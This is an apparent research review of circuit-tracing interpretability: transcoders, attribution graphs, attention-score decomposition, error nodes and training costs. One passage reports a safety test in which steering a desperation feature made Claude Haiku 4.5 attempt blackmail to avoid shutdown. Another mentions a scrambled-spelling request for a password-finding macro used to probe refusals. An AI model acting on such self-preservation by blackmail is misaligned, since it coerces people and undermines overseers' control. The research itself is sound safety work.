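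One possible fix is to penalise each layer's decoder direction separately, so that the penalty for writing to *N* layers is about *N* times the penalty for writing to one, instead of $\sqrt{N}$ times. Another is to limit each feature to a few nearby layers. Either change would lose some of the simplification that makes CLTs attractive.

### Comparing with a known mechanism

Researchers can get around the lack of a known answer by studying a task whose mechanism has already been worked out by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Dunefsky and colleagues studied the same circuit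 in 2024 with per-layer transcoders.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, an average of 79 of which were active per token. Its researchers built a graph for the 1711 sentence and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year across about 100 sentences and calculated how much each feature promoted every possible answer.

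Many of the features were clearly relevant. Several promoted larger numbers, and in ordinary text they were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. But they matched the known neurons only loosely. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" promoted years above 12, and especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. A third contributed only when the year was 11, so it worked more like an entry in a lookup table than a general comparison. One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

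The graph also contained features that the earlier study had not described. One promoted even-numbered years after odd-numbered ones. In ordinary text, it was active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general.

Goodfire suggests that selecting features from a single sentence may have included irrelevant ones, and that averaging over many sentences could give a cleaner circuit. The analysis also considered each feature's direct effect on the output separately, so it might have missed a comparison that several features make together. The researchers did not change any features in the real model. Their results show that a CLT can quickly find relevant parts of a known mechanism, but not that it recovers the mechanism itself.

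Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) built a language model whose true units are known in advance. It has five layers and writes simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but can use only eight at a time, so most of them each respond to one clear concept. A good dictionary for this model should recover these neurons.

One experiment compared an SAE and a transcoder trained on the middle layer, each with as many features as there were neurons. Each neuron was matched to the feature with the most similar output direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE, and the transcoder also did better with other sparsity settings and training methods. This supports using transcoders for circuits. However, many of the transcoder's directions were noticeably wrong even though its reconstruction error was only 1%. The experiment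 covered one layer at a time and didn't include CLTs.

### Which features change behaviour

A feature can have a convincing label, be active on a prompt, and still have no effect on the answer. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers described two features that were both active when a Claude model had to name the colour of grass. Both responded to green in similar texts and promoted similar tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

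The two features differ in their effect because they connect to different features. The researchers ranked these connections by TWERA, the virtual weight corrected for how often two features are active together. The feature that had no effect leads mostly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, such as those in web pages. The effective one leads to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". This suggested that the ineffective feature would matter for a question about hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal value of green and suppressed that feature, the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue.

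They then collected ten groups of three to five similar features, in which only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the effective one. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored as follows:

| Information about each feature | Average position of the effective feature |
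|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Texts and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Predictions based on the texts that researchers normally use to label features were barely better than guessing. Adding the later features helped more than adding the promoted tokens, but the predictions were still poor, and the sample of ten groups was small.

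The same approach helped with a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model attempt blackmail, while strengthening the others did not.

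### Consistency and specificity

Even a circuit that strongly affects the answer may not be specific to the task. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) tested this on six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They found circuits for individual examples, combined the parts that appeared in at least half of those circuits, and measured how much accuracy fell when they removed the combined circuit.

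Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs were consistent across examples. With the main method, a typical example shared 89% of its circuit with the combined circuit. But removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Removing circuits made of individual neurons mainly harmed their own task, but a typical example shared only about 4% of its neurons with the combined circuit.

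Li and Subramani's preliminary results suggest that feature circuits, like circuits of whole MLPs or single neurons, don't achieve both properties. A test of an attribution graph should therefore include a circuit from an unrelated task as a control, since a large drop in accuracy may only mean that the model needs the graph's features for almost every task.

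## Which parts of the computation does the method miss?

Attribution graphs leave out the reasons attention heads attend where they do, the activity that features do not reconstruct, and features that matter because they are inactive. Interventions can test only the connections in the graph.

### Copying without a reason

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to "say Sally" features and to the output. In effect, this explains only that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text. The graph can't show the interesting step, in which the model matches the two occurrences of "Aunt", because the method freezes attention patterns. Earlier methods had explained this behaviour, called induction, in much simpler models, so Ameisen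 and colleagues concede that one could see their result as a step backwards.

The missing step is easy to guess for induction, but harder for a multiple-choice question. Haiku was asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answered "B", and in the graph this answer came from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph did not show how the model had picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues investigated by hand and found three features that seemed to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that these features mattered. But they call their graphs "essentially useless" in the many cases where the important computation happens in attention.

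Most later work has the same gap. Hanna and Ameisen also froze attention patterns in their 2026 study of planning, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that transcoder attribution doesn't cover attention routing.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs

An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions and then converts the scores into shares that sum to 1. The score is a product of two sides:

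$$s = x_q^T\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

Here $x_q$ is the residual stream at the query position, where the head is collecting information, and $x_k$ is the stream at the key position, where it might find some. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this structure to explain attention patterns. They wrote each side as a sum of SAE features, a constant bias and a reconstruction error, and multiplied out the product:

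$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, (v_i^T W_{QK}\, v_j) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

The $a_i$ are the strengths of the features at the query position, the $b_j$ are those at the key position, and each $v$ is a feature's direction. Each term corresponds to one pair of features. Liu and Deng use the same decomposition and separate out the factor in brackets, which depends only on the weights. This factor plays the same role for attention as a virtual weight does for the residual stream, since it is fixed for each pair while the strengths vary from text to text.

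In the "Aunt Sally" text, an attention head at the second "Aunt" might score the "Sally" token as follows. The numbers are invented, and feature strengths are in brackets.

| Query side | Key side | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" (2) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1.5) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "Aunt" (2) | "First name" (1) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bias | "First name" (1) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total score | | | 3.5 |

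If the only other position has a score of 0.5, the head gives "Sally" 95% of its attention. Removing "Name of an aunt or uncle" lowers the score for "Sally" to 0.5, so the head's attention splits evenly between the two positions.

The decomposition explains each score but not how its share of attention depends on the other scores. If the text also mentioned an Aunt Mary with a score of 3.5, the share for "Sally" would fall to 49% even though nothing in the table had changed. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the pairs for every position, including pairs that reduce attention, but they must still check them by hand to learn why a head did not attend somewhere else. The simple formula also leaves out the adjustment that many models make to the two sides according to their positions in the text.

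### Finding the heads that matter

Researchers also need to know which heads to examine. An edge between distant transcoder features combines a huge number of paths through attention heads, and backpropagation adds them up without recording how much each head contributed.

Kamath and colleagues got around this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only features in adjacent layers. Each edge then crosses a single attention layer, and the contribution of head *h* is

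$$a_s\, a_t\, (v_t^T\, W^h_{OV}\, v_s)\, \alpha^h$$

where *s* and *t* are the source and target features and $\alpha^h$ is the share of attention that the head gives to the source's position. The drawback is that edges now also pass through the original MLPs, so they lose the linearity that transcoders provide and may hold only for the prompt in question. Kamath and colleagues accepted this because the alternatives they tried accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs.

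### What the pairs revealed

In the "Aunt Sally" text, the method found both halves of the induction mechanism. At the first "Sally", one set of heads matches "first name" features with features for a title before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". These heads copy the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, and copy "Sally".

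To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the key side of the second set of heads, leaving the rest of the model's activity alone. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones fail.

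On the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads always favoured correct answers, and did so more strongly when the context required a choice between options. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C, again only on the key side, changed the model's answer.

Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of the expected mechanism, in which the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question. In both cases, the graph ran from fairly generic features on "banana" to features for whether the statement was correct, and differences in the inputs to those later features didn't explain the opposite answers.

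The difference came from two groups of attention heads. Those that Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and add a signal that the statement is plausible. Discordance heads attend when the two clash, and add a signal that something is wrong. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score of the concordance heads and lowers that of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" does the reverse. Weakening one "yellow" feature and strengthening one "red" feature on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, apparently by checking whether the numbers fit a sequence that goes up in fives. An ordinary attribution graph could not have shown these two groups separately, because it adds all heads together.

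### Too many pairs and too many heads

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of active features. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, there are 10,000 pairs for each head. Reconstruction errors also matter more than for ordinary edges, because they affect both sides of the product. If the features capture 80% of what a head reads on each side, the pairs of features account for only 64% of the score.

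A ranked list of pairs is still manageable if a few pairs dominate. But in the sentence about "Aunt Mary Sue", for example, Kamath and colleagues found at least two strong, independent matches. "Mary" at the query position matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other.

An attention behaviour may also be spread over several heads, as a feature can be spread over several neurons. Researchers call this attention superposition. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested for it in *Progress on Attention* with a multitoken transcoder, a dictionary whose features each move information between positions using their own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the dictionary typically needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and its features looked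 worse. In another experiment, a dictionary trained on two attention layers together needed about half as many active features as two dictionaries trained on the layers separately, so attention behaviour seems to be spread over layers too.

Inspecting attention heads one at a time can mislead. If three heads each contribute a third of a behaviour, each head's pairs also reflect its unrelated functions.

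### Units trained for attention

The natural remedy is to replace the attention heads with sparse units, as transcoders do for MLPs. Multitoken transcoders do this only partly, because they reuse the original attention patterns and can't explain them. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to rebuild the patterns from matched pairs of query and key features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features did not make it more accurate.

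He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a full replacement, called Lorsa, that computes its own attention patterns. Each Lorsa unit is a small attention head that reads one direction from earlier positions and writes one direction at the current position. Its activation is

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}\, (w_v \cdot x_j)$$

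where $A_{i,j}$ is the unit's attention from position *i* to position *j*, and $w_v$ is the direction it reads. Lorsa learns to predict the output of the original attention layer while keeping only the units with the largest activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, it replaces the 32 heads of each layer with about 32,000 units, of which 128 are active per token.

Some of these units are much more specific than ordinary heads. On the prompt "36+62=", three of them carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. In an automated comparison on Pythia-160M, Lorsa units were about as interpretable as SAE features. Lorsa won six comparisons, lost three and tied fifteen. About a quarter of the units corresponded to behaviour that is spread over several heads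 in the original model.

The method again has trouble explaining why a head attends where it does. Accuracy fell sharply when He and colleagues simplified the part of each unit that computes attention scores, so they kept that part at its original size and shared it among groups of 64 or 128 units. Units in a group therefore have the same attention pattern, even when their functions seem unrelated. This fits with the failure of Jermyn and colleagues' matched pairs and with the "Mary Sue" example. Where a head attends may depend on several matches at once, in which case no single pair of directions can describe it. He and colleagues also found that most of their units were never active, which wastes much of the computation.

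Attribution graphs can now include Lorsa units. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page lists a set released in April 2026 by OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group behind Lorsa. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how users can build graphs from these units and MLP transcoders together. When users select an attention node, they see the pairs of features that contribute most to its attention score. This combines two steps that *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) carried out separately, first tracing a circuit through transcoders and then interpreting the important attention scores in it.

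Another option is to change the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues GPT-2's training so that most of its attention connections become exactly zero. On ten pruned graphs, explaining 90% of the attention effects took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. This makes the graphs easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

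### What error nodes hide

Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain how the model determined which option in the multiple-choice question should get the "correct answer" features. The graph suggested that features for 1945 and for the end of World War II both contributed, but most of the input from other tokens came from error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the computation further.

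Researchers often call the activity behind error nodes dark matter, and in one case it made up nearly the whole graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for an office macro that would search for passwords, writing the request with scrambled letters and random capitals. The model refused, with refusal features active at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The model had evidently understood enough of the request to refuse it, but the dictionary had learned from ordinary text and had few features suited to such spelling. This is a serious problem for safety research, because attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

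Ameisen and colleagues note that their feature labels are usually much too coarse to predict exactly when and how strongly a feature is active. Error nodes don't capture this imprecision, because the feature itself reconstructs the model's activity correctly.

Researchers have also removed the errors to test how much they matter. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examined a circuit for subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B and found that removing the residual stream's error nodes completely destroyed the model's performance. Marks and colleagues had seen severe disruption in a much smaller model. These results don't prove that the errors contain information about grammar, because removing them at many places at once also puts the model in a state that ordinary text would never produce, and that alone could ruin its predictions.

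### Do larger dictionaries explain the rest?

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that concepts the dictionary had no room for account for only part of what error nodes contain, so larger dictionaries would not eliminate them entirely.

Their method relies on the fact that a missing feature leaves a recognisable kind of error. Suppose the dictionary lacks a direction *v* of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the others. The error is then $(v \cdot x)\,v$, which is a linear function of the activity *x*. A matrix *B* fitted to predict the error from the activity would find it. Engels and colleagues therefore split the error into two parts:

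$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

Missing features should mostly end up in the linear part. The nonlinear part would contain whatever a sum of fixed directions cannot express, along with mistakes the SAE introduces.

Engels and colleagues split the error of published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models into linear and nonlinear parts. The linear part made up about half of the error, though its share varied widely between SAEs. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, wider dictionaries with the same number of active features had a smaller linear part, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant across SAEs whose sizes differed by orders of magnitude. In other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width, although there were fewer SAEs to compare. Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.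 When Engels and colleagues extrapolated the trend to even wider dictionaries, some of the linear part also remained.

Several tests suggest that the two parts are different. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

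A better method of choosing feature strengths, with the dictionary unchanged, reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely affected the nonlinear part. A poor encoder is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the nonlinear error. Allowing more active features per token reduced this error, but it also gives people more features to read.

These results come from SAEs and may not carry over exactly to transcoders, but Ameisen et al. saw a similar pattern in cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Adding features improved the graphs' replacement and completeness scores a lot at first, then less and less. He et al. found that Lorsa's errors resembled those of an SAE trained on the same attention layer, both in direction and in which tokens were hardest. Because the two methods are quite different, this resemblance suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the model's activity or from the sparsity assumption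 both methods share.

Using all of the model's own neurons as nodes eliminates MLP errors. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph with every neuron has a perfect replacement score of 1. But such a graph has thousands of active units per token. When graphs were limited to a more readable 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope's transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

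### Features that matter because they are silent

Leaving inactive features out of an attribution graph keeps the graph small, but those features sometimes matter to the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues take their example from Lindsey and colleagues' companion study of Haiku. Haiku has "can't answer" features that lead it to decline a question. Other features, which represent familiar names and questions the model can answer, suppress them. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers partly because its "can't answer" features have been switched off, but the graph shows neither these inactive features nor their suppression.

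The graph leaves out inactive features because they have no effect on anything later in the network. Suppose the form of a question adds 1.0 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, a familiar name subtracts 0.8, and the feature's threshold is 0.5. With an unfamiliar name, the input is 1.0 and the feature is active. With "Michael Jordan", the input is 0.2, so the feature is inactive and the graph omits it. Its incoming edges are still easy to calculate, because they depend on the activity of their sources, not their target. If researchers add the feature to the graph by hand, the edge of −0.8 from the familiar name appears.

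The method can miss part of the explanation for a hallucination, where a model states something false instead of declining to answer. A person's name might be familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" feature even though the model has very little information about that person. The graph would show where the false answer came from, but not why the model failed to decline.

It is hard to choose which of the millions of inactive features to add. Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one about a familiar name such as Michael Jordan and the other about an unfamiliar one, "Michael Batkin". They looked at features active on at least one prompt in each pair. The "can't answer" features are inactive for Jordan but active for Batkin, so the comparison reveals them.

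Pairs of prompts like this work well when researchers already suspect what matters. A researcher who had never thought about familiarity would have no reason to compare Michael Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin. Needing a hypothesis weakens one of the main attractions of attribution graphs, that researchers can explore them without one. The two prompts can also differ in ways other than familiarity. For example, only the Jordan prompt is likely to activate features for basketball.

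Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search that removes active features one at a time and records which inactive features become active. This would take one model run per active feature, or thousands of runs even for a short prompt. It could also miss features that have more than one suppressor. If two features for Michael Jordan each subtracted 0.8 in the example, the total input to "can't answer" would be −0.6. Removing either one would raise the input only to 0.2, and "can't answer" would stay inactive.

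## What does it cost to cover every layer of a large model?

An attribution graph can take only seconds or minutes to compute, but first someone has to train dictionaries for every layer of the model. The compute needed for that training depends on the number of features, the amount of text, and the model's width and depth. Depth matters most for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs).

### How the number of parameters grows

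Suppose a model has *L* layers and a residual stream of *d* numbers, and its dictionaries have *F* features in total. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), each feature has one encoder direction and one decoder direction, each with *d* numbers. Leaving out small terms such as thresholds, the number of parameters is

$$N_{PLT} = 2dF$$

A CLT feature also has one encoder direction, but it has a separate decoder direction for its own layer and every later one. A feature at the first layer therefore has *L* decoders and a feature at the last layer has one. If every layer has the same number of features, the average is (*L* + 1)/2:

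$$N_{CLT} = dF\left(1 + \frac{L+1}{2}\right)$$

Ameisen and colleagues say that a CLT for a model with *L* layers has roughly *L*/2 times as many decoder parameters as PLTs with the same number of features. Deeper models also usually need more features in total. If the number of features per layer stays the same, doubling the depth doubles the size of a set of PLTs but roughly quadruples the size of a CLT.

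Google's Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers. With 2 million features, a CLT for it has 2,304 × 2,000,000 × 14.5 parameters, or about 67 billion, which is 26 times as many as the model has. PLTs with the same number of features would have about 9 billion.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to compute the output and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. For 1 billion tokens, this is about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 3.8 × 10²⁰, or about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed. The table applies the same formula to two larger models.

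| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 | 61 |
| Width of the residual stream | 2,304 | 3,584 | 7,168 |
| Features | 2 million | 5 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion | 16 billion |
| CLT parameters | 67 billion | 400 billion | 6.9 trillion |
| Operations, by the formula | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 7.3 × 10²¹ | 6.6 × 10²³ |
| Operations, published estimate | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ | none |
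| H100 hours | 210 | 3,844 | about 370,000 |

At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the two Gemma runs would cost about $600 and $11,500. The second is 18 times as expensive, but the model's greater width and depth account for a factor of only about 2.4. The rest comes from using more features and more text.

### What the extrapolation assumes

The last column is an extrapolation to a trillion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, using the same number of features and tokens as the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The estimated cost is about $1.1 million, which a large AI company could afford, but the estimate depends on several assumptions.

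The most doubtful assumption is that 30 million features would be enough. The Haiku CLT left more than a fifth of the MLP outputs unexplained, and a much larger model probably represents more concepts. Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps almost in proportion to the number of features, so ten times as many features would need nearly a hundred times as much computation. They describe their choices as rough guesses, not precise scaling laws.

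The estimate also assumes that the chips run at half their peak speed. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B, using 300 million tokens. This took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours, while the formula gives only about 20. An academic group may therefore need several times as much chip time as the published estimates.

Kimi K2 Thinking is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs and uses only a few of them for each token. A transcoder could learn to predict their combined output, but the Gemma estimates come from models with one MLP per layer, so they don't show how many features a mixture-of-experts layer would need.

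The formula covers only one successful training run. Researchers usually need several runs to find good settings, and they often want dictionaries of different sizes. For the first Gemma Scope, in 2024, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 2,000 sparse autoencoders (SAEs), counting every width and sparsity level. This took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, or roughly 6 × 10²² operations. That is about nine times the estimate for a single CLT on Gemma 2 9B, even though an SAE needs much less computation per feature.

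### Memory

A CLT can be too large for the available hardware even when the number of operations is manageable. Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores two extra numbers for every parameter. In their joint review of circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues report that the parameters can be stored in 16 bits, but that training generally becomes unstable unless each extra number is stored in 32 bits. Each parameter then takes up ten bytes, including the extra numbers.

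The CLT for Gemma 2 2B would need about 670 gigabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of a server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s. PLTs for the same model would need about 92 gigabytes, and researchers can train them one layer at a time, whereas they have to train all of a CLT's layers together. The hypothetical CLT for Kimi K2 Thinking would fill the memory of more than 860 H100s, even without storing any of the model's activations.

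When a CLT is spread over many chips, they have to exchange partial results for every layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that each chip does as much arithmetic as it would for a PLT but sends *L* times as much data over the network. They advise anyone training a CLT to spend more time optimising network communication.

### Storage

Dictionaries are trained on the model's activations, which take up far more space than the text that produced them. A transcoder needs the input and output of every MLP. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, so each token produces 16 × 2 × 2,048 numbers, or about 131 kilobytes at 16-bit precision. The activations for a billion tokens take up about 131 terabytes, which matches the joint review's figure of more than 130 terabytes.

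Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes) of activations for the first Gemma Scope. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

Researchers can avoid storing a model's activity by running the model again whenever they need it, but this is usually more expensive. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating it once. Stored data is also easier to shuffle, so that neighbouring tokens from one document do not all arrive together. Ameisen and colleagues found that performance was significantly worse without shuffling, while the joint review found that skipping it made training less stable but had little effect on the final result. If the review's finding holds generally, groups with little disk space lose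 less by computing activity as they go than the first result suggests.

### Which models have dictionaries for every layer

Gemma Scope covered every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but only three of the 46 layers of the 27B model. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of Gemma 3 27B with single-layer dictionaries, but it covers much less with dictionaries that connect layers. McDougall and colleagues trained full CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger models have only four-layer crosscoders. In the 27B model, those four layers are spread across 62, so a crosscoder can show that a feature is present at two depths without showing the steps in between.

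Other open collections show the same pattern. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Alibaba models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. The SAEs all describe the residual stream, and the collection includes no transcoders. For the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, each set of SAEs has about 5.2 million features and 54 billion parameters. A CLT with as many features would have about 900 billion parameters.

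*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) used PLTs on models with up to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

For much larger models, researchers have mostly covered a single layer. According to Longterm Wiki's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, Anthropic learned 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. All of them came from one middle layer. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has slightly fewer features, spread over the whole model. Anthropic has not published Haiku's depth, but if it had 30 layers, the average would be a million features per layer. A CLT can therefore follow the computation from start to finish, but in much less detail at each stage than a single-layer dictionary can provide for its one layer.

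The company Goodfire has worked on the largest open models. In *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), it released two SAEs for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. The file names in Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* suggest that both SAEs are for layer 37.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a similar project on Kimi K2 Thinking. The researchers collected activity from one layer on 3 billion tokens, which filled about 33 terabytes after compression. Ten servers with eight chips each could collect this data in six hours, whereas a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week. Training transcoders on all 61 layers would require 122 vectors per token instead of one. For 16 billion tokens, that would take about 21 petabytes, close to the amount Google stored for the first Gemma Scope. A large company could therefore store this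 much data, though a university group probably couldn't.

| Model | Parameters | Layers covered | Dictionaries that connect layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | up to 1 billion | All | CLTs for all layers |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | All | CLT for all layers |
| Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B | up to 27 billion | All | Crosscoders for four layers |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | All | None in *Qwen-Scope* |
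| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | One | None |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | One | None |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public | All | CLT for all layers |

Models have kept growing. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The largest model in *Qwen-Scope* is 80 times smaller, and Gemma 2 2B is about a thousand times smaller. Anthropic can train dictionaries for its own models, but even it sometimes uses only a single layer. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for examining Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on one layer about two thirds of the way up the model.

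### What the technical savings achieve

Exploiting sparsity could reduce computation the most. In the Gemma 2 2B example, the decoders account for 93% of the CLT's parameters, and ordinary matrix multiplication uses all of them for every token, even though only a few hundred of the 2 million features are active at a time. Software called a sparse kernel looks up only the decoder directions of the active features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate, without having used sparse kernels, that they could reduce the number of operations by a factor of up to *L*/2. McDougall and colleagues used them and report that the number of operations grows roughly in proportion to depth instead of its square.

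Sparse multiplication reduces computing time less than it reduces the number of operations, because memory speed limits how quickly scattered rows of a large matrix can be looked up. The time also depends heavily on the software. In the joint review's benchmark, the same sparse multiplication took 0.84 seconds with the fastest kernels and 8.35 seconds with the slowest.

Sparse kernels also help only when few features are active, and many are active at the start of training. CLT-Forge, the library by Draye and colleagues, tracks the number of active features and switches to sparse kernels automatically. For a dictionary with 32 times as many features per layer as the residual stream has dimensions, the sparse method becomes faster once the number of active features falls to around 100. The Llama CLT reached that point within the first third of its training.

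None of this makes the CLT smaller, so researchers still have to divide it among many chips. CLT-Forge gives each chip a share of the features instead of a full copy of the CLT, which greatly reduces the memory per chip and speeds up training. EleutherAI's library instead divides the decoder by output dimension and sends only the active features over the network. For Llama 3.2 1B, a full set of reconstructed MLP outputs has 32,768 numbers per token. If 100 features are active, their strengths and positions in the dictionary take up only 200 numbers. In a test on four chips, the library reached 48% of the theoretical speed this way, compared with 40% when it divided the dictionary by feature.

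McDougall and colleagues save time by starting a CLT or crosscoder from finished single-layer dictionaries, which are quicker to train and can be trained in parallel. The combined dictionary starts with too many active features, so they gradually lower the target number over 50,000 steps. In one crosscoder, the decoder directions were still fairly similar to their starting values after training, which suggests the single-layer features were a good approximation. McDougall and colleagues don't report how much time this method saved.

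CLT-Forge also reduces storage by rounding the stored activity to 8-bit numbers and compressing it. Draye and colleagues say this cut the data for their Llama run about fivefold, from about 20 terabytes to around 4, though their own benchmark shows a reduction of at most 3.6 times. The rounding introduces an error of 12.5%, so the CLT is trained to reproduce slightly distorted activity.

Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* had already announced open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, along with EleutherAI's training library, before Draye and colleagues described CLT-Forge. They nevertheless believe it is the first open-source software to train a CLT on a model with a billion parameters. CLT-Forge is more distinctive for combining training, labelling, graph computation and display in one package.

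Another possibility is to let each feature write to only a few nearby layers, which could also make CLTs more faithful to the model. A limit of four layers would cut the CLT for Gemma 2 2B from 67 billion parameters to about 23 billion. The joint review lists this as an open question because nobody yet knows how much of a CLT's advantage comes from long-range connections.

### Human time per graph

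Adding chips doesn't shorten the time people need to read attribution graphs. Users had generated more than 7,000 of these graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025. At one to two hours each, annotating all of them by hand would take one person four to eight years of full-time work.

Language models can do part of this work cheaply. Patel and colleagues' method uses GPT-5 mini and costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph with 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585. Annotating their 1,000 Wikipedia graphs would therefore have cost around $50, whereas people would have needed at least 1,000 hours.

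The researchers read only ten of the 1,000 graphs and found two interesting, so nobody knows how many of the other 990 are. The low price also depends on heavy pruning, which may remove the unusual parts of a computation before the graphs reach the language model.

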